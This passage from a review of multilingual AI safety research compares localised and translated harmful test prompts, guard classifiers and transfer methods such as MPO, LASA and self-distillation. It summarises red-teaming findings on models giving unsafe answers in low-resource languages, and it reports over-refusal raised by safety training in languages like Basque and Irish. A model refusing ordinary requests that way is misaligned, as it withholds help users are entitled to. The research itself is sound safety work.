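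A translator can get a slur's literal meaning right and still lose the insult. One prompt in the dataset by Neuwinger and colleagues asks in Ukrainian for a system to track people online. The generic version targets political dissidents, while the localised version targets "moskali", a derogatory wartime term for Russians. Translating the English prompt would not produce that word, and translating the word into English as "Russians" would remove the hostility that makes the request worse.

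Translation also changes the register, or level of formality, and it tends to produce one standard language at a time, but many people don't write that way. Speakers of Singlish mix English with words and grammar from Malay and several Chinese languages, often within a sentence, so neither standard English nor standard Malay examples look much like their messages. Lemofouet and colleagues try to address this with a translation method for Singlish that tries to keep the toxicity of the original text. Ordinary translation can soften a threat or an insult, so the training example's label no longer fits.

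### Global and local harms

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian et al., 2024) was an early attempt to find out whether local harms need their own training data. Paid native speakers wrote 7,419 harmful prompts in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. They labelled a prompt "global" if people everywhere would recognise the harm, and "local" if recognising it takes cultural or historical knowledge. One local prompt, in Filipino, asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. To recognise the harm, a reader has to know that the Badjao are an Indigenous people whom the Philippine education system has left out.

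Overall, 34% of the prompts were local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. In English, 42% were local, so English data isn't culturally neutral. Translating it carries over prompts about harms that mainly make sense in English-speaking countries.

Aakanksha and colleagues left Serbian and Filipino out of training because their base model, an early version of Aya 23 8B, didn't support them. In each of the remaining six languages, they took 50 global and 50 local prompts and had another model, Command R+, write variations. Two models answered each prompt and GPT-4 chose the better answer, which gave 5,457 safety examples. The researchers then compared three training mixes: safety examples only, general-purpose examples only, and a more realistic mix with 15% safety examples.

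With the 15% mix, SFT reduced harmful answers to translated prompts by 56.6% relative to the base model. SFT followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7%, and that model won 71% of comparisons with the base model on ordinary requests. The researchers then repeated the training with only global or only local safety examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to the prompts that native speakers wrote.

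| Safety examples | SFT, local prompts | SFT, global prompts | SFT + DPO, local prompts | SFT + DPO, global prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 11.4 | 12.7 | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 10.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.5 | 12.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on global examples alone reduced local harms about as much as training on both kinds, so much of what the model learned from global examples also applied to local harms. After DPO, local examples worked best, even against global harms. This is hard to explain. If the local examples had taught the model something the global ones didn't, adding them to the global ones should have helped too, but it brought almost no improvement. Some of the local examples' advantage could be due to chance.

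The measurements are also least reliable for the local prompts. When native speakers checked a sample, they judged 30.5% of the answers from the SFT and DPO model to be harmful, while GPT-4 flagged only 14.4%. For the base model, the figures were 56.7% and 30.8%. By both counts, training cut harmful answers roughly in half. But GPT-4 missed many harmful answers, and Aakanksha and colleagues suspect that it judges culturally sensitive prompts less well. In French, harmful answers became less common overall after training but more common for local prompts.

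The experiment compares local content with global content, not native writing with translation, because all the safety examples derive from prompts that native speakers wrote. The Hindi writers used Latin letters, as many people do online, but the researchers converted the text to Hindi script before using it, so the data lost this feature of the original writing.

For each general-purpose example, GPT-4 chose between a machine-translated answer and one that Command R+ wrote directly in the target language. It preferred the directly written answer in 56% of cases overall and around 70% in most languages. This comparison is rough, and some of the preference may reflect the quality of the original answers rather than their translation.

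### Building localised prompts from templates

Hiring native speakers to write harmful prompts in dozens of languages is slow and expensive. Neuwinger and colleagues automated the work by extending the fill-in-the-blank templates behind their translated prompts. Their pipeline turns an English request into a localised one in six steps:

1. A model removes the words that make the request harmful. A request for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate, for example, becomes a request for a message encouraging [target group] to join in the [harmful activity] of a [victim].
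2. A second model checks that the template makes sense on its own and still expresses the harm. If it fails, the first model gets two more tries before the pipeline drops the request.
3. The first model translates the text around the blanks. The second checks the translation, and a repair step rewrites only the faulty passages.
4. The first model writes two paraphrases of the translation and fills each version with generic terms. In one German version, football fans harass the opposing team's referee.
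5. For the localised version, a model looks for suitable entries on a "cultural card", a list of groups, organisations, events, public figures and sensitive topics for that language. An entry has to fit the type of blank, make historical sense and not turn a victim into a perpetrator.
6. The first model writes the request around the chosen entry and adjusts the grammar. A final check confirms that the request is coherent and still harmful.

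In the German example, the localised version uses a far-right insult for naturalised citizens and asks the Identitarian Movement, a far-right group, to harass them. Olmo-3-7B refused all five generic versions of the request but wrote the message for the localised one. After Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on their data, it refused the localised version too.

But the localised request differs in more than its cultural setting. Mobilising extremists against a minority is more serious than sending football fans after a referee. In a Swiss German example about discrimination in hiring, the targets changed from older people to asylum seekers. Every version keeps the harm label of the English original, and Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that a local reference can make a request more severe than its label suggests.

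The method also depends on how accurately models can describe each place. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the cultural cards and Gemini checked them, while the researchers reviewed cards by hand only for a few languages they knew. A Yoruba card may therefore describe Yoruba speakers poorly if Gemma was trained on little Yoruba text. Yoruba speakers could write a better card, but developers would then have to decide whose view of local norms to use. Like Oppong and colleagues' localised prompts, the pipeline's prompts start from English requests, so they too are unlikely to reveal harms with no English counterpart.

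Native or fluent speakers with experience in AI safety or content moderation reviewed the prompts and gave them an average of 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. These averages include English and German, which scored close to 5 for naturalness. The only Greek reviewer gave 3.38 for naturalness and 3.23 for cultural fit. In comments across the study, reviewers mentioned literal translations and unfamiliar institutions.

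Reviewers were more doubtful about the safety labels. They endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They judged 19% of the "harmless" labels wrong and were unsure about 12%. Such mistakes could harm training as well as testing. If a developer pairs a harmful prompt with a helpful answer because the prompt was mislabeled "harmless", the example trains the model to help with harmful requests.

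### Do localised prompts expose more failures?

In a paired test across languages, 5 of 7 leading models gave unsafe answers less often to localised prompts than to translated ones on HarmBench, and 6 of 7 did so on WildGuardMix. Llama-3.3-70B's average unsafe-answer rate on HarmBench fell from 5.3% with translated prompts to 2.6% with localised ones, while Apertus-8B's rose from 10.1% to 12.2%.

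A local reference may make the harm more obvious, since a model trained on text about an extremist group has a clear reason to refuse a request involving it. The selection of prompts may also matter, since only 27% of the HarmBench templates had a blank that suited an entry on a cultural card, and models may refuse those requests more readily anyway.

Neuwinger and colleagues then held the wording fixed and changed only the words in the blanks. Localised and generic versions now produced unsafe answers about equally often, but on different requests. The researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

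overlap = behaviours that both versions break / behaviours that at least one version breaks

The measured overlap between the harmful behaviours for which the generic and localised versions got unsafe answers was between 0.40 and 0.45. For example, if each version gets unsafe answers for seven behaviours and four are the same, they cover ten different behaviours between them, so the overlap is 4/10, or 0.40. When only one version got an unsafe answer for a behaviour, it was the localised version about 45% of the time.

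A developer who tested only translated prompts would therefore miss some failures. It is less clear that culture explains these failures, because models are also sensitive to which generic words fill a blank. On the WildGuardMix prompts, testing a single filling per template missed roughly half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer. The same sensitivity may explain part of the low overlap between localised and generic versions, in which case two sets of generic fillings would also give somewhat different results. The results support using localised prompts to widen a test, as Neuwinger and colleagues recommend, but not treating them as a harder test.

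### Translated and adapted data for guard models

Much of the evidence comparing kinds of training data comes from guard models, which are separate classifiers that label a user's prompt or an assistant's answer as safe or unsafe so that the application can block unsafe ones. Alignment changes how the assistant itself answers. A guard only has to recognise a harmful Thai message, but an aligned assistant must also write a suitable reply in Thai, so data that is good enough for a guard may be too stilted for training an assistant.

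In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) built a guard dataset of 386,661 examples in nine languages without hiring native speakers to write any of it. They used one model to pick out culturally specific examples from an English safety dataset and another to adapt them to each target culture. They kept the examples in English at this stage because open models handle English better. In the Indian version, for instance, a request for jokes about Jews became one for jokes about Sardars (Sikh men). Several models then checked that the safety label still applied, and Google Translate translated the examples into the target languages. Finally, the researchers translated the text back into English and dropped any example whose safety label had changed.

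They scored the guards with F1, which combines two shares. P is the share of flagged texts that are really harmful, and R is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows the average F1 across eight tests, on a scale from 0 to 100. All four guards use the same underlying model.

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 64.22 |
| Translated | 81.69 |
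| Translated, with cultural adaptation | 82.78 |
| As above, with extra adversarial prompts and quality filtering | 84.17 |

Cultural adaptation contributed little compared with translation. It raised the score on CultureGuard's own test set by only 0.7 points for prompts and 0.1 for answers, even though that set contains adapted examples. The largest gain, four points, was on a test of prompts from another project. Perhaps the adapted training examples helped mainly by adding variety.

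These results may also underestimate how much good localisation could help. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5, and the adapting model sometimes changed only surface details or returned the text unchanged. The adapted data also kept the English dataset's harm categories, so the guard couldn't learn a category that exists only in Japan, for example.

Several of the tests consist largely of translated text, which favours a guard trained on translations, but native speakers wrote the prompts from Aakanksha and colleagues. On those prompts, translated training data raised the F1 score from 70.95 to 93.81, and cultural adaptation raised it to 94.90. Translation seems to help with native writing too. However, every prompt in that set is harmful, so a guard that became more likely to flag any message, harmless or not, could also score higher.

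The guard didn't need data in every language either. Joshi and colleagues trained versions of it on different numbers of languages and tested them on prompts in 17 languages. The average F1 was 79.1 with two training languages, 84.3 with four, and only 85.3 with twelve.

Evidence from Singapore supports local data more strongly. The Singapore government uses LionGuard 2, a guard that Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built for English, Chinese, Malay and, to some extent, Tamil. They trained a small classifier rather than fine-tuning a large model. Its inputs are embeddings, lists of numbers from an OpenAI model that represent the meaning of a text. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, the training data included Singlish and harm categories specific to Singapore, and adding naively translated data made the guard worse. LionGuard 2 did better than several commercial and open systems across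 17 benchmarks, including both local tests and public English ones.

Translation may have helped one project and hurt the other because they started with different data. Joshi and colleagues compared translated data with having almost no data outside English. Tan and colleagues already had good local data, so translated examples could dilute it with language that Singaporeans don't use. If so, translated data is most useful when a developer has nothing better, and becomes less useful as the developer gets more local data.

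### Better translation, and translation into English

Filtering out poor translations can greatly reduce the amount of translated data needed. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi study in which researchers translated English preference data with Llama-3.1-405B, which preserved computer code, formulas and web links that standard translation systems corrupted. They then removed poor translations and aligned a model using SFT followed by DPO. The model did at least as well with 40,000 filtered examples as with 200,000 unfiltered ones. Unlike the guard experiments, this study aligned the assistant itself.

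A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more from checking translations than from producing five times as many. This result doesn't show how either set would compare with examples written by Hindi speakers.

For guards, developers can also keep the training data in English and translate the user's message. Lemofouet and colleagues report that, for most low-resource languages, translating a text into English before classifying it detected toxicity better than using a multilingual classifier. An English classifier has far more training examples, and a translated message may resemble them enough for it to work well. Translation errors may not matter if the toxic meaning survives.

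This approach casts doubt on the claim that every language needs its own safety data, at least for detecting toxicity. But because it relies on translation, it may miss a slur that has no English equivalent or misinterpret a message in Singlish. It also doesn't improve the assistant itself. A guard can block a dangerous answer in Hausa, but translating the exchange for the guard doesn't help a user whose harmless question the assistant refuses or answers in confused language.

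## Can a model be aligned in a language without a full dataset in it?

A model can often be trained to refuse harmful requests in a language without a full dataset in it. Several methods sharply reduce unsafe answers in languages such as Swahili and Bengali with about 100 translated examples, with translated prompts alone, or with no training data in the language. Most of them transfer behaviour that the model already shows in English, so they work poorly when the model is very weak in the language, and they can't teach it about harms that its English training left out.

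| Method | How it works | What it needs in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | Makes the model prefer refusals as strongly as it does in English | About 100 translated preference pairs |
| Self-distillation | Trains the model to answer as it would if it also had the English prompt | Translated prompts |
| Consistency loss | Makes translations of the same prompt look alike inside the model | Translated prompts |
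| LASA | Detects harm in a layer that groups prompts by meaning | No training data |
| Soteria | Changes the attention heads behind harmful output in one language | Examples for locating the heads |
| Layer swapping | Combines an English safety model with a model tuned for the language | 70,000 to 80,000 instruction examples |
| Meta-learning | Finds a starting point that adapts quickly to a new language | About 100 preference pairs |

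### Matching the English preference for refusal

Ordinary DPO on translated pairs learns from whatever the translation contains, including its mistakes. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the model's own English behaviour as the target instead. They measure how much more probable a safe answer y⁺ is than an unsafe answer y⁻, and call the difference the reward gap:

RG = (1/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (1/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x)

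Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer, so each term is an average log-probability per token. Without this averaging, the comparison would depend heavily on length, because refusals are usually short and harmful answers long. Multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO) then pushes the gap in the target language towards the English one:

L₁ = E[(β · RG_target − RG_English)²]

The English gap comes from a frozen copy of the model, so it stays fixed during training. The constant β is a scaling factor. A second term, L₂, penalises changes in the model's internal representation of English prompts. The full loss is L₁ + L₂.

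Suppose the frozen model gives the tokens of an English refusal an average log-probability of −0.4 and the tokens of the harmful answer an average of −2.0. The English gap is then 1.6. The table gives values for the Swahili translation of the same pair, with β set to 1.

| Stage of training | Refusal | Harmful answer | Swahili gap | L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.5 | −1.6 | 0.1 | (0.1 − 1.6)² = 2.25 |
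| Partway | −0.9 | −1.9 | 1.0 | (1.0 − 1.6)² = 0.36 |
| Matched | −0.5 | −2.1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Too far | −0.3 | −2.5 | 2.2 | (2.2 − 1.6)² = 0.36 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the preference for the refusal grows, whereas MPO's loss rises again once the Swahili gap passes the English one. This limits how much the model can learn from the quirks of a bad translation, but it also makes MPO copy English failures. If the model preferred the harmful answer in English, with a gap of −0.5, the loss would pull the Swahili gap down from 0.1 to −0.5.

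Models generally give safer answers in languages where the reward gap is larger. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili, and the unsafe-answer rates were 9%, 15% and 57%. But Qwen2.5-7B had a much higher unsafe-answer rate in Swahili than in Bengali (98% against 69%), even though its gap was slightly larger in Swahili (0.20 against 0.14).

Zhao and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 100 English preference pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, then trained every method on all 700 pairs. On MultiJail, MPO cut Llama's average unsafe-answer rate from 31.9% to 6.0%, compared with 14.7% for DPO and 11.5% for ORPO, the best of the other methods. DPO barely changed the Swahili rate (37.8% to 37.1%), while MPO reduced it to 10.8%. MPO also reduced the Bengali rate from 49.5% to 12.4%. Gemma-2-9B was safer to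 begin with and improved less, from 20.3% to 16.5% in Bengali. MPO had little effect on general knowledge in either model.

The results depended heavily on the target language. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the English gap with the Arabic one, Llama's average rate fell only to 17.0%. With the Bengali gap as the target, it rose to 58.2%, far above where it started. Setting every target to 1.58, the average English gap, also brought limited gains, so the model benefited from targets that reflected how strongly to refuse each request. But for Qwen2.5, whose training data also included a lot of Chinese, the Chinese gap worked better than the English one.

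### Training on prompts without answers

Writing or translating good answers is harder than translating prompts, so *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* uses the model's own answers. The method sets up two copies of the model. The "student" receives a harmful prompt in a language such as Javanese. The "teacher" receives the same prompt, the English original and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Javanese. Training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Afterwards, the model should refuse the Javanese prompt without the English one.

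Some tokens matter more than others. Whether an answer begins with "I can't" or "First, take" largely decides whether it is safe, while later words may matter little. The method therefore weights the difference between student and teacher at each token by:

w = (1 − H) × (1 − p)

H is the teacher's uncertainty about the next token, scaled from 0 to 1, and p is the probability the student gives the teacher's preferred token. If the teacher is almost certain (H = 0.1) and the student gives that token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student gives it 0.9, the weight is 0.09. The method then rescales the weights within each answer. The weights help, but most of the improvement comes from the distillation. In one version of the method, Llama-3-8B's average unsafe-answer rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 3.3% without the weights and to 2.0% with them.

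The training prompts were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, with none in Swahili or Javanese. After training with the method, Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1% in Swahili and from 39.4% to 5.1% in Javanese. Ordinary DPO on the same four languages did almost as well in Javanese (6.7%) but left Swahili at 53.3%.

Qwen3-8B did much worse in Swahili, where the combined rate of unsafe and invalid answers fell only from 94.9% to 63.8%. Invalid answers made up 57.1 percentage points of that 63.8%, and unsafe answers only 6.7. The model reasoned safely in English but couldn't write a usable answer in Swahili. The rates of around 95% after ordinary SFT and DPO also include invalid answers, so they don't mean that the model gave harmful help on almost every harmful Swahili prompt.

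Giving the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English prompt and reasoning instruction still lowered Llama-3's unsafe-answer rate, but it also cut the model's score on a multilingual exam from 48.2% to 18.6%. The researchers suspect that the student learned a shortcut to the refusal rather than how to recognise harm.

The paper estimates that producing answers for preference tuning with GPT-4o cost $1,200, while producing them for self-distillation cost nothing. That saving would matter little to a large developer. Self-distillation is more useful where no available model writes good answers in the language. It still requires accurate translations of the prompts and a teacher model with strong safeguards in English to transfer.

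Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, also add only translated prompts, but they change the model's representations rather than its answers. They run ordinary DPO on English preference pairs and add a consistency loss that makes the translations of each prompt point the same way in the model's internal space. To compute it, they take one vector per language for a given prompt, scale each to length 1 and stack them into a matrix. The matrix has singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how the vectors spread over independent directions. If all the vectors lie along one line, only σ₁ is above zero. The loss for one prompt in m languages is:

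L = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / (exp(σ₁/τ) + … + exp(σₘ/τ))]

The constant τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences between the singular values. If two languages' vectors have a cosine similarity of c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). With τ = 1, perpendicular vectors give two singular values of 1 and a loss of 0.693. At a similarity of 0.6, the values are 1.26 and 0.63 and the loss is 0.426. If the vectors match exactly, the values are 1.41 and 0 and the loss is 0.218.

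The experiment uses English-only DPO as a control to measure what the translated prompts add. The table gives the percentage of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that were safe on held-out prompts from the training collection.

| Training | English | Bengali | Urdu | Pashto | Kurdish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 | 53.3 | 33.9 | 21.1 | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| English DPO | 99.4 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 30.0 | 17.2 | 7.2 |
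| MPO | 81.1 | 77.2 | 70.6 | 59.4 | 42.8 | 4.4 |
| English DPO with consistency loss | 99.4 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 97.2 | 92.8 |

Training on English preference pairs alone helped little in Pashto, Kurdish or Swahili. Adding the translated prompts brought all three above 90%, even though the training data had no answers in those languages. In Gemma-2-9B, Kurdish rose from 18.9% to 95.0%, whereas English-only DPO slightly lowered it. The improvement extended to languages outside the training data. On MultiJail, Qwen's unsafe-answer rate in Javanese fell from 10.2% to 0.3%, compared with 4.1% after English-only DPO.

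Alongside these gains, Qwen's general ability fell slightly. In the training languages, its score on a multilingual exam dropped from 51.2% to 48.5%, while Gemma's rose from 51.4% to 53.5%. Bu and colleagues applied the training loss to the final layer, which gave the highest safety rates. Applying it to a middle layer preserved more of Qwen's general ability but made the model less safe.

The consistency loss brings translations of one prompt together but does not keep different prompts apart, so a model that represented every prompt identically would also minimise it. The English DPO data therefore has to keep harmful and harmless requests distinct. If that data contains few harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model could become too cautious in every language.

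### Detecting harm without training data in the language

*LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on safety data in English, Chinese and Korean only, then tested them in Swahili, Bengali and other languages. Its method, language-agnostic semantic alignment, relies on a pattern the researchers found in several models. The early and late layers tend to group prompts by language, while a layer near the middle groups them by meaning. At that layer, "How can I build a bomb?" in Swahili is closer to the same question in English than to a different question in Swahili.

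To find this layer, Yang and colleagues translated a set of prompts and computed two silhouette scores for each layer, one for grouping by meaning and one for grouping by language:

chosen layer = the layer with the largest (S_meaning − S_language)

The researchers used a middle layer of each model, layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. They froze the model and trained a small classifier on that layer's activations to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The classifier has less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model. They then fine-tuned the model to write its answers with the classifier's score as an extra input. If the middle layer represents a Swahili request like its English equivalent, the classifier can flag it without any Swahili training examples.

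The table compares LASA with ordinary methods trained on the same three languages. It gives the unsafe-answer rate in Swahili, in per cent.

| Model and test | Original | DPO | MPO | ORPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 46 | 19 | 28 | 28 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 58 | 29 | 31 | 23 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | 56 | 47 | 46 | 45 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 86 | 70 | 72 | 56 | 25 |

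LASA did best in Swahili every time, but not always in Bengali. On HarmBench, Llama gave unsafe answers to 17% of the Bengali prompts after LASA and 15% after ORPO. Scores on general tests stayed level or improved slightly for both models.

These results support the idea that low-resource languages activate a shared safety signal too weakly, and they also show how comprehension limits the method. Across the Qwen2.5 family, the classifier became more accurate in Swahili as the models' Swahili exam scores rose, with smaller gains at higher scores. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve that explained 98.8% of the variation, but such a close fit is less impressive with three adjustable constants and only a few models. The direction of the relationship still makes sense, because a middle layer can't group Swahili prompts by meaning unless the model understands them.

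Prompts with an indirect meaning were harder. In these prompts, emojis replaced words, and decoding them sometimes took several steps of reasoning. LASA reduced the unsafe-answer rate on these prompts from 33% to 11%, while ORPO reduced it to 4%. A local insult or euphemism might cause the same difficulty, because its harmful meaning may not be apparent in the middle layer. The classifier also gives only one score for harm, and the experiments left out prompts whose risk depends on how the model answers.

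### Changing selected parameters

Another approach changes only the parts of the model involved in unsafe behaviour. Soteria, discussed in Lemofouet and colleagues' review, modifies language-specific attention heads, changing about 3% of the model's parameters. It selects the heads separately for each language, so a developer still needs examples to locate them. Sparse weight editing, a related approach, changes a small selection of individual weights.

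Layer swapping builds a new model out of parts of existing ones. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, start with one base model and fine-tune two copies. They train an English "safety expert" on 2,000 English safety examples, and a "language expert" on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They then combine the experts in three steps:

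1. For each layer, they measure how much each expert's parameters changed relative to the base model.
2. They convert these changes into shares of each expert's total change.
3. They take the layer from the expert with the larger share, or average the two versions if the shares are nearly equal.

If a layer accounts for 4% of the safety expert's total change and 3% of the language expert's, the new model gets the safety expert's version. A finer variant makes this choice separately for the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. Combining the experts requires no further training, but the method still needs substantial data in the target language. It also assumes that the layers that changed most matter most, which may not be true.

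The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers on MultiJail across the four languages. The first figure in each cell is from a judge based on Gemma 3, and the second is from Qwen3Guard.

| Base model | Original | Language expert | English safety expert | Layer-wise swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 / 32.6 | 53.9 / 37.8 | 24.2 / 16.0 | 31.4 / 18.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 / 22.2 | 51.9 / 32.3 | 41.3 / 21.6 | 38.1 / 21.5 |

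The swapped models were safer than the language experts, but for Llama the plain English safety expert was safer still, even though it had no training in the target languages beyond what Llama already had. For Qwen3, the swapped models and the English safety expert were close, and neither improved safety in Swahili.

A less safe model might be worth having if it understood the language better, but Llama's language experts had little extra ability to contribute. They beat the original model on reading comprehension in three of the four languages, but the original did best on mathematics and on the translated general-knowledge exam, where it averaged 37.3%, compared with 35.3% for the language experts and 36.0% for the swapped models. A developer who already had the English safety expert would therefore have gained little from the swap, though the result could be different with a better language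 expert.

### Learning from 100 preference pairs

In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) use preference data from several languages to find a starting point from which a model can quickly learn another. They then fine-tune the model on as few as 100 preference pairs in the target language. This approach, called meta-learning, doesn't aim to make every language behave like English.

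Joint training looks for parameters that work well across the training languages as they stand. Meta-learning looks for parameters that work well after a short round of fine-tuning in each one. If ω stands for the parameters, ℓ for a language and α for the size of a training step, it minimises:

L_meta(ω) = E_ℓ[ L_ℓ( ω − α∇L_ℓ(ω) ) ]

The expression inside the outer brackets gives the parameters after one training step in language ℓ. The loss measures how good those parameters are.

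A model with a single parameter w shows the difference between joint training and meta-learning. Let its loss be w² in language A, where the best value is 0, and 0.25(w − 4)² in language B, where the best value is 4. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses, which gives w = 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, one fine-tuning step from there reaches 0 in language A but only 1.6 in language B. Meta-learning starts at w = 4 instead. Language A still reaches 0 in one step, and language B is already at its best value. This starting point is worse for language A before fine-tuning, but the combined loss after fine-tuning is lower.

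Lin and colleagues tried meta-learning with DPO and with reinforcement learning. With 100 pairs in the target language, it improved win rates by up to 33.4% over the baselines. These included ordinary DPO, joint training on the same languages, and a system that used GPT-4o to translate prompts and answers through a high-resource language. The gains were clearest in Gemma3 270M, a very small model. In BLOOM 7.1B, an older multilingual model, meta-learned DPO did about as well as the baselines or better.

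With more data, the advantage became less consistent. The table gives win rates against the original model for French, in per cent.

| Model and French pairs | DPO on French alone | Joint training, then French | Meta-learning, then French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 270M, 4,000 pairs | 56.2 | 65.7 | 66.6 |
| Gemma3 270M, 40,000 pairs | 54.0 | 65.6 | 75.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B, 8,000 pairs | 64.9 | 56.9 | 65.2 |
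| BLOOM 7.1B, 40,000 pairs | 67.4 | 73.7 | 71.4 |

For Gemma with 4,000 pairs, nearly all of the improvement over French-only DPO came from using other languages, and meta-learning added less than a point. For BLOOM with 40,000 pairs, joint training did better than meta-learning. The researchers expected meta-learning's advantage to shrink with more data, because meta-training used fewer than 20,000 samples. Its ten-point lead for Gemma at 40,000 pairs doesn't fit that explanation.

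The experiments are also weak evidence about languages that a model barely knows. The target languages in these larger runs were French, Catalan and Romanian. Limiting French to 100 pairs simulates a shortage of preference data, but not of French in pre-training. In a separate test, BLOOM adapted to French about equally well after meta-training on Romance languages or on distant ones such as Vietnamese and Hindi. This suggests the source languages needn't be closely related to the target, but it doesn't show that the method would work in the other direction, from French to Kannada.

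Lin and colleagues measured instruction-following, not safety, using a reward model as the judge. They trained the reward model on the full preference dataset, which was also the source of the fine-tuning pairs. A high win rate therefore shows that the fine-tuned model learned the preferences in this dataset, which speakers of the language might not share.

### How far the Swahili results can be trusted

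Several groups tested MPO in Swahili as a baseline for their own methods, so their results can be compared. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers on MultiJail before and after MPO.

| Tested by | Model | Swahili in the training data? | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 37.8 → 10.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | No | 46.0 → 28.0 |
| Bu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 30.8 → 0.3 |
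| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | No | 56.0 → 46.0 |
| *Self-Distillation* | Llama-3-8B | No | 69.5 → 14.9 |
| *Self-Distillation* | Qwen3-8B | No | 94.9 → 72.4 |

MPO reduced the rate every time. For the two models that appear twice, it helped more when the training data included Swahili, so even machine-translated pairs seem to have contributed something that English data couldn't. But the groups used different training data and settings, and they measured very different starting rates for the same models. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 30.8% of the Swahili prompts in one study and 56% in another, so a developer can't rank the methods by comparing their best figures across papers.

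The choice of test can reverse a result. In Bu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5 after MPO gave almost no unsafe answers to MultiJail's Swahili prompts, but only 4.4% of its Swahili answers on their other test counted as safe. The two tests may treat confused answers differently. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, count every answer except a meaningful refusal as a failure, so turning nonsense into refusals improves the score even though it prevents no harm.

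Judges add another source of error. Shin and Hwang's two judges rated 55.9% and 14.7% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's Swahili answers as unsafe. When people checked 50 of the answers in translation, they agreed with the first judge on 64% and with the second on 70%. With judges this unreliable, differences of a few points between methods in Swahili mean very little.

The largest gap in the evidence for these safety methods is over-refusal. Their main results come from harmful prompts, exams, mathematics and, in some cases, everyday conversation. In the 44-language experiment by Neuwinger and colleagues, safety training raised over-refusal in some languages outside the training data, such as Basque and Irish. These methods depend even more on transfer between languages, so they need to be tested for over-refusal too.

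### What copying English leaves out

Zhao and colleagues defend using English as the standard by arguing that safety guidelines are universal, citing the rules that OpenAI and Meta set for users everywhere. This is reasonable for requests such as help building a bomb, which should get the same refusal in Bengali as in English. It is less convincing for insults, laws and customs that vary from place to place. Zhao and colleagues leave aligning models with different cultural values to future work.

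Each method can miss a local harm for a different reason. MPO takes its target from the English version of a prompt. If translation removes an insult, the model may refuse the English version only weakly, and MPO then trains it to refuse just as weakly in the other language. In self-distillation, the teacher also receives the original prompt, so it could react to the insult, but only if the model has already learned what the insult means. LASA's classifier can learn only the kinds of harm in its English, Chinese and Korean examples.

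The consistency loss treats differences between languages as errors. Bu and colleagues define a consistent model as one that keeps the same stance on a property such as safety or values when asked the same question in different languages. A model would be less consistent by this definition if it gave a stricter answer in Ukrainian because a word is more hostile in that language. Developers could leave such prompts out of the consistency training, but they would need local knowledge to identify them.

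Using a different source language doesn't solve the problem. Chinese worked as the source for some Qwen models, but Bengali and Swahili failed badly for Llama, because Llama refused too weakly in them. Only languages in which a model is already well aligned can serve as the source, and these already have the most alignment data.

Soteria and meta-learning are in a different category because both still adapt the model to each language. Soteria changes parameters selected for that language, and meta-learning ends with fine-tuning on pairs from it. They are lightweight forms of language-specific tuning rather than alternatives to it. Layer swapping is also language-specific, and it needs considerable data because each language requires its own expert.

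Meta-learning could in principle teach a norm that English lacks, if speakers of the target language chose the 100 pairs. Lin and colleagues didn't test this. Their main dataset derives from Alpaca, a collection of English instructions, so its pairs probably contain little that is specific to the places where people speak the target languages.

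## What does language-specific fine-tuning cost, and where does it fail?

Labelling alignment data in one more language costs perhaps tens of thousands of dollars, which is cheap for a large AI developer. Qualified raters and a base model already competent in the language are harder to find, and developers have to repeat part of the work for each new model.

### A budget for one language

A hypothetical project that collects 5,000 preference pairs in one language would need 1,000 hours of labeling if two raters each spent six minutes on every pair. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, the labels would cost $15,000 per language, or $1.5 million for 100 languages. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) point out in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* that the cost grows in proportion to the number of pairs.

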